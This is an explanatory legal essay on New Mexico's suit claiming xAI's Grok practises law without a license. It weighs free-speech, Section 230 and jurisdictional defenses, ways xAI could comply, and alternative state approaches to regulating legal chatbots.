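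If a judge applied strict scrutiny, New Mexico would struggle to defend its claim, because it would have to explain why it couldn't protect people by requiring warnings, punishing false advertising or letting injured users sue. The state could still forbid xAI from falsely presenting Grok as a lawyer, because the First Amendment gives fraud little protection.

### Whose speech Grok's answers are

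All of this assumes that Grok's answers count as speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She blames his conversations with one of the chatbots. The company asked Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds.

Conway refused in May 2025. According to Legal Newsline, she wrote that the company hadn't explained why "words strung together" by a language model are speech. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are "at this stage". She left open whether a chatbot's output is protected, and the case settled in January 2026 before she decided, according to *The Listener's First Amendment*.

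FIRE, a free-speech group, calls Conway's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) makes a similar critique. The critics are right that the output looks like speech to anyone who reads it. But free-speech law has usually protected people who have something to say, and nobody at Character Technologies had read what its chatbot told the boy. In a 2024 case about social media, Justice Barrett similarly questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice of its own when it lets an AI decide which posts to remove.

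Another judge took a different approach in the same month as Conway's ruling. ChatGPT had falsely described a radio host, Mark Walters, as an embezzler, and he sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI partly because Walters, as a public figure, couldn't meet the high standard of proof that the First Amendment requires. She applied that standard much as she would have to a newspaper. No appeals court appears to have settled the question since. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a Florida case in which the parties were still arguing about it in October 2026.

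xAI has already taken a position. In April 2026 it sued Colorado over a law against discrimination by AI systems, and xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) treats a requirement to change Grok's output as a requirement to change xAI's own speech. In July it also sued Minnesota over a ban on technology that makes fake nude images of real people, according to Fortune (2026).

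xAI has a reasonable case that Grok's answers are its own speech. Its engineers choose what Grok learns from and train it to respond in certain ways, so the answers reflect human decisions even if no human wrote them. But this position would weaken the rest of xAI's defense. If Grok's words are xAI's speech, then xAI is telling the tenant that her landlord owes her $900, and it could hardly argue that nobody gave her legal advice. Defendants may make inconsistent arguments in the alternative, but the state would certainly quote the Colorado complaint.

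### The user's right to hear the answer

xAI can avoid that problem by relying on its users' rights. The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. In 1965, the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court protected the addressees and didn't need to decide whether the foreign senders had any rights. In 1976 it relied partly on customers' interests when it struck down Virginia's ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs.

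TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that readers' right to receive the text is the best basis for protecting chatbots, because the text's effect on the reader matters, not its source. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Branum, who supports protecting chatbot output, warns that without such protection a state could order chatbots to recognize only two genders, or only marriages between people of the same race. Even Conway accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive what its chatbots wrote.

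This is the closest constitutional law comes to Frieth's objection, which is also about the people who ask. A tenant who wants to know whether she can get her $900 back has a real interest in hearing an answer, and New Mexico would be deciding for her that Grok's answer isn't good enough.

But the listener's right doesn't settle whether the state may require a license. Upsolve's future clients had the same interest, and 114 people had signed a petition saying they wanted free legal advice from Udo-Okon, but Kaplan still upheld the rules. If listeners could always choose an unlicensed adviser, states couldn't license advisers at all. The right is therefore most useful for proving that the First Amendment protects Grok's answers, though the state would still have a good chance of passing the test.

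### Section 230

Internet companies usually have another defense in Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The statute overrides inconsistent state law, so it can defeat a claim by a state attorney general.

Section 230 protects a company only against liability for information from "another" provider, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. If the tenant posts her question about the carpet on X and a stranger replies with bad advice, the statute protects X. But if Grok writes the reply, xAI is at least partly responsible for creating it.

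xAI might argue that Grok only rearranges what other people have written, since it learned from their text. But no website contains an answer about this tenant's carpet, and a lawyer who learned the law from books is still the author of her own letters. xAI could also point out that the user's question prompted the answer. That isn't persuasive either, because the tenant supplied the facts and Grok supplied the legal conclusion, which is the part the state objects to.

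The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Mexico, interpreted Section 230 in a 2009 case about a website that sold people's telephone records. Outside researchers had obtained the records, but the court held the company responsible for them because it had paid for exactly that kind of information. A company that designed a system to answer users' questions seems at least as responsible for the answers. During arguments in a 2023 case about Google, Justice Gorsuch also suggested that Section 230 wouldn't cover new material an AI had generated, but his remark wasn't part of a ruling.

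The defense works better when Grok displays someone else's words. If it quotes a legal aid group's page on deposits, xAI can plausibly say that the group provided the information. But such a quotation would usually be legal information, which Grok may lawfully give anyway.

Section 230 protection is also hard to reconcile with xAI's free-speech argument. The Third Circuit held in 2024 that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect the company from a claim based on them. If Grok's answers are xAI's speech, that reasoning applies even more strongly to xAI, because Grok generates its answers, while TikTok recommended videos that other people had made.

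### Why the case will probably stay in state court

Torrez pleaded no federal claims, which makes it difficult for xAI to move the case to federal court. A defendant can generally do that only if the plaintiff could have filed there. Judges look at the plaintiff's claims and not at the defenses, so the defenses xAI will raise under the First Amendment and perhaps Section 230 don't help it move the case.

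Federal courts also hear disputes over state law between citizens of different states, but New Mexico's suit doesn't qualify because a state isn't a citizen of any state. xAI could still argue that one of the state's claims depends on a disputed point of federal law, or that federal law has replaced state law on the whole subject. Neither argument looks promising for a claim about New Mexico's rules on practicing law.

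In Colorado and Minnesota, xAI sued first, which let it choose federal court. It could try the same in New Mexico, but federal judges usually refuse to interfere once a state has begun its own enforcement suit.

State judges must also apply the Constitution and federal statutes, so xAI keeps all of its defenses. But it will have to present them to a judge in Santa Fe, and an appeal could reach the New Mexico Supreme Court. That court would then decide whether its own rule on practicing law violates the First Amendment, and only the US Supreme Court could review its decision.

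### Whether Washington has limited such suits

In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium would still have largely spared general laws that states applied equally to AI and comparable systems. Congress does not appear to have passed a similar limit since. The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, deals with intimate images published without consent and doesn't affect the claim about legal advice.

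President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states and called for legislation to override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

The order doesn't prevent New Mexico from suing, because a president can direct federal agencies but can't cancel a state's laws by executive order. The Justice Department could support xAI in court, but it would still need a constitutional provision or a federal statute that overrides New Mexico's rule. The rule is also an awkward target for a campaign against AI laws, because New Mexico adopted it for people and *Guardian Abstract* dates from 1978. Most of the suit concerns sexual images of children and adults, which makes opposing it even less attractive for the federal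 government.

Federal law overrides state licensing rules for some kinds of legal work. In *Sperry v. Florida* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that Florida couldn't stop a non-lawyer from preparing patent applications, because federal law let him represent clients before the Patent Office. This exception covers people whom a federal agency has authorized to do particular work, and no federal agency has authorized Grok to advise anyone about a security deposit.

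## What an order against Grok would change, and other ways to regulate

New Mexico wants a judge to permanently ban the defendants from practicing law or medicine in the state without a license. xAI would learn very little from an order in those words alone, because unlicensed practice is already illegal and the dispute is about what counts as unlicensed practice. Courts normally expect an injunction to specify what it forbids. In *Guardian Abstract*, for example, the title company could keep filling in forms but had to stop giving advice. A judge would have to make a similar distinction for Grok.

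The order would bind only the defendants. Someone could still ask ChatGPT or Claude a legal question that Grok refused to answer. An order against xAI alone would therefore do little to cut New Mexicans off from legal answers or protect them from bad ones. Both effects would grow if other companies changed their chatbots to avoid being sued.

### Four ways xAI could comply

Suppose a tenant in Las Cruces gets a notice to pay $1,200 in overdue rent or move out. She has already paid $400 of it, and the landlord kept the money. She asks Grok whether she has to leave and whether the $400 makes a difference.

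The simplest way for xAI to comply is to have Grok refuse every legal question. Only that would fully satisfy the claim as reportedly pleaded, because the state objects to Grok answering legal questions at all. But New Mexico law doesn't require that much. If Grok refused, the tenant wouldn't learn from it that a landlord's notice isn't a court order, and she might leave a home she could have kept. But Grok also couldn't give her a confident wrong answer, and she might call a legal aid office instead.

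Refusing legal questions is also hard because tenants tend to ask about landlords and rent without mentioning the law. If a tenant types "my landlord wants me out by Friday, help", Grok has to recognize that this is a legal question before it can decline to answer.

Giving only general information comes closest to what *Guardian Abstract* allows. A New Mexico judge could borrow wording from Utah's rule on unauthorized practice, which the Utah Supreme Court's *Workgroup Meeting* (2026) reprints. That rule lets nonlawyers offer general opinions about "possible legal rights, remedies, defenses, procedures, options, or strategies", but not advice on another person's facts. Grok could then explain how an eviction case works, what defenses tenants have, and when a partial payment matters, so the tenant would know what to ask at the hearing. It couldn't tell her whether her $400 defeats this notice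 or whether she was likely to win.

That would probably satisfy New Mexico law, but not the state's claim read literally. Keeping Grok within the limit would be difficult. Grok would bring up part payments because she had mentioned hers, and a judge could consider that choice advice. If xAI avoided this by making Grok ignore the facts she gave, she would get a long explanation of evictions, most of it irrelevant to her.

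Adding warnings would burden xAI the least. The tenant could still get answers from Grok, and the state would have a harder time accusing xAI of holding Grok out as a lawyer or deceiving users. But a warning isn't a license, so it wouldn't defeat the claim that Grok practices law without one. Judging by the experiments on disclaimers, it probably wouldn't make her much more careful either.

A warning about confidentiality might help the tenant more than "I am not a lawyer", because she is less likely to know already that her messages may not be confidential. An opponent in a lawsuit normally can't demand to see what someone told her lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), one of several rulings that the Utah document cites, a federal court refused this protection to conversations with Claude because Claude isn't an attorney. People can sometimes keep material they prepare for a lawsuit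 private on other grounds, but courts disagree about whether that covers chatbot conversations. If the tenant tells Grok that her brother has been living with her in breach of the lease, her landlord may be able to obtain the message and use it against her.

Finally, Grok could send the tenant to a licensed lawyer, perhaps with a summary of her facts. The advice she got would then be confidential and would come from someone a disciplinary board can punish. This would satisfy the licensing claim if Grok left the advice to the lawyer. xAI would have to use independent lawyers or legal aid groups, because *Norvell* probably rules out using its own attorneys. The tenant would have trouble finding a lawyer, though, because most private lawyers would charge her more than the $800 she still owes, and legal aid offices can't take everyone.

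### Who goes without a lawyer

The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to legal aid groups, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help, or none, for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. New Mexico has one of the country's highest poverty rates, so the share there is probably at least as high.

More lawyers would close only part of that gap. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, from IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, points out that many people never look for help because they don't realize their problem is a legal one. A chatbot can tell them so when they ask about something else, such as how to write to a landlord, and even a refusal would give them a hint that the problem is legal.

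Many people already use chatbots this way, including one in six people in Britain with a recent legal dispute. Courtroom5, an AI platform, has helped tens of thousands of people conduct their own cases, according to an IAALS report cited in ABA Journal's *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*.

That number shows demand, but it doesn't measure how many of those people did better than they would have alone. Escher and colleagues cite worse results for AI-drafted court papers, which is evidence against a benefit, though the software may not be the cause. The case for access therefore rests mostly on how little help people have now. That is a good reason not to take a source of help away casually, but it doesn't prove that the help works.

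### What bad answers cost

Documented losses to users come mainly from court sanctions, such as the $10,000 order in Missouri. These probably understate the harm, because if the tenant in Las Cruces moves out over a wrong answer, no court will hear about it. The Utah working group, which advises the state's supreme court on legal technology, warns that harm to consumers may be "playing out in real time" but does not estimate its extent.

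Opponents pay as well, and Nippon Life puts the cost of dealing with Dela Torre's filings at $300,000. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), Brown Rudnick lawyers Matthew Richardson and Jase Panebianco advise companies to prepare for more AI-drafted filings by setting up procedures to spot them and standard replies to their usual defects. A large insurer can do that, but a landlord who rents out one house has to pay a lawyer by the hour to read whatever the tenant files.

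Richardson and Panebianco also make a case for licensing, arguing that AI companies benefit from the legal profession's discipline without accepting the same responsibility. Lawyers can be sued for malpractice over reckless advice and can lose their licenses for unethical conduct, while chatbots have so far faced neither risk. Law firms stand to lose business to chatbots, but that doesn't make the point about accountability wrong.

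For courts, the most visible burden is checking citations. A federal judge in New York complained in 2025 of an "epidemic" of fake cases. The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, which opposes a different bill, argues that judges in the state already have enough power to deal with filings that cite them. In some lawsuits, for example, they can award up to $10,000 in attorney's fees for frivolous conduct. But judges impose sanctions only after they and the other side have read the filings, and a tenant who couldn't pay her rent probably can't pay a fine. The sanctions also don't apply to the company whose chatbot wrote the filings.

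An order limiting Grok to general information might not help courts much, because drafting is what lets one person file dozens of motions. If the judge were mainly concerned about the burden on courts, it would make more sense to restrict Grok's drafting of court papers and leave it freer to explain people's options. *Norvell* supports that restriction more than any other. The tenant would still need to answer an eviction suit in time, so the order should at least let Grok help her with the court's own forms.

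### Whether liability makes companies restrict too much

Several companies have already faced the kind of pressure that Frieth expects to cause over-restriction and identity checks, and the results have varied widely.

xAI's own record with images gives Frieth little support. After the outcry of January 2026, attorneys general said that xAI's new measures appeared to have reduced the number of sexualized images, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. SpaceXSI also says that it acts against users' accounts and notifies the police when people try to get around its safeguards, as Rankin reports. But it didn't withdraw the image tool, and the states now suing accuse it of restricting too little.

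Chatbot makers haven't retreated from legal advice so far either. Newer chatbots generally give more of it than older ones, despite OpenAI's ban on tailored advice. Three months after Nippon Life sued OpenAI, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which gave much more legal advice than an older Claude model. It is early to judge, though, because no court has yet made a chatbot company pay for practicing law.

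Character Technologies behaved much more as Frieth predicts. While Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death was pending, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters, and it introduced age checks. This removed many harmless conversations along with the dangerous ones. New York's legislature then passed limits on chatbots for minors in June 2026 that Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) describes as among the strictest in the country. To follow rules for minors, a company needs some way to tell which users are minors.

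A rule against unlicensed legal advice protects adults and children alike, so it gives a company less reason to check identities. xAI would need to estimate whether a user was in New Mexico, which it can usually do from her internet connection. It might also want to keep giving full answers to lawyers, who can check them, but it would then have to verify that they were lawyers. The tenant wouldn't have to show identification, but she would get a worse answer than her landlord's attorney.

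Small developers are more likely to give up than xAI is, because a general chatbot like Grok can drop legal questions and keep nearly all its users. In May 2026, Sateesh Nori, who works on access to justice in New York, showed the Utah group Roxanne AI, which deals with housing conditions, and Depositron, which only helps tenants recover security deposits. According to the group's minutes, both tools might have to shut down under New York's proposed law on chatbot advice. Legislators narrowed the bill eleven days later, so the danger has probably receded.

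An injunction could also have a stronger effect than the threat of a lawsuit. xAI can't predict every reply Grok will give, so if the order forbade all difficult legal advice, a single reply that broke it might lead to a contempt hearing. xAI would then be tempted to make Grok refuse all legal questions. The judge could reduce that temptation by instead ordering xAI to take specific steps, such as training Grok to stay within the limit and testing it regularly, so that one stray answer wouldn't put the company in contempt.

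### Other ways to regulate legal chatbots

The licensing rules had critics before New Mexico's claim against Grok. In August 2025 the National Center for State Courts' *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* called the patchwork of state rules a significant barrier to AI tools for everyday legal problems. The Utah group notes that lawyers report unlicensed practice more often than consumers do, which some scholars take as a sign that the rules mainly keep out competitors. It adds that tax software applies the law to a customer's facts, yet nobody tries to shut it down.

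States are trying or considering several alternatives to a suit like New Mexico's:

| Approach | What it forbids | Who enforces it | Could Grok tell the tenant whether her $400 defeats the notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico's suit | Giving legal advice without a license | The attorney general, though bar associations and people who lose money can also sue | Probably not |
| New York's bill | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional | The attorney general | Yes, if it doesn't pose as a lawyer |
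| Exemption with a notice | Offering legal software without the notice | Whoever enforces the licensing rules | Yes, with the notice |
| Supervised trial | Offering unlicensed services without approval | The court's own regulators | Only after approval |
| Non-prosecution policy | The same things as before, but the regulator holds back | The regulator that adopted the policy | Yes, if xAI meets the conditions |
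| Liability for errors | Nothing beforehand, but the company pays for harmful mistakes | The people harmed | Yes, at xAI's risk |

### New York's bill on impersonation

Much of the criticism of New York's bill concerns wording that its sponsors have since replaced. The original version barred a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" that it would be a crime for an unlicensed person to give (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A6545A*, 2025). By March 2026 the Senate's version also covered the unauthorized practice of law, according to Yolin's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (2026). People could sue for the harm they suffered, and telling users they were talking to a chatbot was no defense.

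Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) warned that a New York bill might soon leave residents unable to consult a chatbot about the law. *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)*, from the state's Business Council, opposed the bill and asked legislators to protect products that identify themselves as AI, claim no license and refer users to professionals. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that the bill was presented as a measure against impersonation but covered far more.

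In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez, the Senate sponsor, replied that people could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot didn't present it as coming from a licensed professional. The critics had read the bill more accurately, because the words "substantive response, information, or advice" contained no such limit. A chatbot that never claimed to be a lawyer could still have broken the law.

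Legislators amended the Senate bill on 26 May 2026 to bring it closer to what Gonzalez had described. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), the company that runs a chatbot may not "knowingly permit" it to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a person. The company isn't liable if a user deliberately gets around its safeguards. Only the attorney general can enforce the ban, by seeking an injunction and up to $15,000 a day. A year-long violation could cost the company up to about $5.5 million, much less than New Mexico could demand if a judge counted every answer as a separate violation.

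The bill doesn't define "impersonate". A chatbot that wrote "as your attorney, I advise you to stay" would be impersonating a lawyer, but it probably wouldn't be if it left out "as your attorney". That makes the bill easier to obey than New Mexico's rule, but it doesn't protect the tenant from bad advice from a chatbot that never claims to be a lawyer. She may be just as likely to follow that advice, because laypeople readily trust legal advice from ChatGPT.

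The bill hasn't become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it went back to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026 and lists no vote by the full Senate. On 5 August, Gonzalez introduced a nearly identical bill that also covers teachers, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Legislators don't appear to have passed that bill either.

The New York State Bar Association's AI committee gave the earlier version qualified support in the association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026). It argued that companies should be liable for chatbots that break the rules on professional conduct, but thought that one bill covering professions as different as medicine and interior design would be hard to enforce and might discourage legitimate uses of AI. It preferred to regulate one profession at a time, starting where health, safety or constitutional rights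 were most at stake. The committee also doubted that a chatbot's notice could always match the largest text on the website, a requirement still in the bill.

### An exemption for software with a notice

Utah may follow Texas, which exempts legal software that carries a clear notice. Utah defines practicing law as advising people or drafting documents for them by applying the law to their own circumstances, so an answer about the tenant's $400 would plainly count. In August 2026 the Utah group proposed an exception for technology-based tools, including AI, that give users three warnings:

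1. the tool isn't an attorney and doesn't provide the same advice or service that one could;
2. what users tell it isn't confidential and could be used in litigation;
3. it can make mistakes and doesn't replace advice from a licensed lawyer.

The proposal is a draft, and the group hadn't decided whether a lawyer should also have to be involved. According to the Utah Supreme Court's *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), the justices appeared interested in an exception for AI and open to disclaimers. Lucian Pera, a Tennessee legal ethics lawyer, favors a similar exemption because, as he told the ABA Journal, uncertainty about the rules discourages people from building legal tools.

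An exemption would give xAI certainty in exchange for very little, but the tenant would bear most of the risk. Warnings do little to stop people from following bad advice, and companies often write contracts that limit what users can recover. Pera told the Utah group that some of these terms may violate consumer-protection law. The proposed rule leaves consumers' other remedies in place, but those remedies would be worth little if courts enforced the limits.

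New Mexico's Legislature might not be able to pass an exemption like Texas's. The state's Supreme Court has denied legislators the power to let unlicensed people practice in magistrate courts, and it might object to a statute on chatbots too. The court could create an exemption through its own rules, as Utah's court would.

England and Wales take a more radical approach, reserving only certain legal work for licensed professionals. Ordinary legal advice isn't on the list, so someone without a license may tell a tenant what her rights are. Frieth's objection wouldn't apply there. The Utah group considered dividing legal work this way but decided against it because it thought AI was changing too fast for any list to stay current.

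### Supervised trials and promises not to prosecute

Utah has already tried supervision. In August 2020 its Supreme Court opened a "sandbox" where companies could offer legal services that the rules would otherwise forbid, if they got approval and reported their results. The court hoped to attract new technology, perhaps even an AI lawyer. Only one company won approval for a service with little or no lawyer involvement, and it withdrew before launching. Three others won approval for software with some lawyer involvement, and one has since left the sandbox.

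The Utah group's main explanation is that the sandbox opened before chatbots could do much legal work, and once they could, people started using them without anyone asking Utah for permission. Approval was also slow and expensive. The sandbox was run by two full-time employees and a volunteer board that met monthly, and it had no technology specialists.

Companies in the sandbox with software-based services drew few complaints relative to the number of services they provided. That is encouraging, but the data were limited and nobody collects comparable figures for lawyers. The results also can't be applied to Grok, because lawyers took part in those services. A trial could still suit a tool like Depositron, which does one job that lawyers can check. A chatbot that answers questions on every area of law and changes with each new version would be much harder to approve.

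In September 2025, Colorado's lawyer regulator adopted a three-year policy of generally not pursuing certain providers of legal technology. According to IAALS's *Colorado's New Non-Prosecution Policy Seeks to Balance Innovation, Access, and Consumer Safety*, providers must disclose that they aren't licensed, have lawyers supervise the service or check its quality, explain their privacy practices and get users to acknowledge the service's limits. The policy excludes cases about incarceration, safety or custody, and providers that mislead or harm their customers lose its protection. Jessica Yates, who heads the regulator, said the policy should help people such as those in disputes with their landlords.

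The policy was still in force in September 2026, when the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel's *Understanding Practice of Law* (2026) repeated that the office considers actual and potential harm before deciding whether to pursue someone. Grok would probably not qualify if, as New Mexico says, it has largely dropped its disclaimers. xAI would also need to show that lawyers check Grok's legal answers.

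A regulator can adopt such a policy much faster than a court can change its rules, but the policy isn't law and guarantees nothing. It would be even weaker in New Mexico. If the State Bar promised not to sue companies over legal chatbots, Torrez could still sue, and so could anyone who lost money because of unauthorized practice. A policy from the attorney general would protect companies better, at least until a new attorney general took office.

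### Liability for harmful errors

The last alternative is to make companies pay when a wrong answer hurts someone, whether or not anyone had a license. If Grok wrongly told the tenant in Las Cruces that she had to leave at once, and she lost her home because of it, xAI would owe her compensation. This approach best fits Frieth's concern about people asking about their own rights, because xAI would owe nothing for telling her correctly how to keep her home.

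The Utah group doubts that people who can't afford a lawyer could afford to sue an AI company. New Mexico has already partly solved this serious problem for unauthorized practice through its minimum award and attorney's fees. Legislators could offer the same for harmful errors. The tenant would still have to prove that the answer was wrong and that she left because of it, but a saved conversation would be better evidence than most people have of what an adviser told them.

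Legislators would also have to decide how good an answer must be. If xAI had to pay for every mistake a careful lawyer would have avoided, it might make Grok refuse hard questions, as it might under a licensing order. If it had to pay only for mistakes that reasonable testing would have caught, it would have a reason to test Grok on New Mexico law and to make it ask about part payments before telling anyone to move out.
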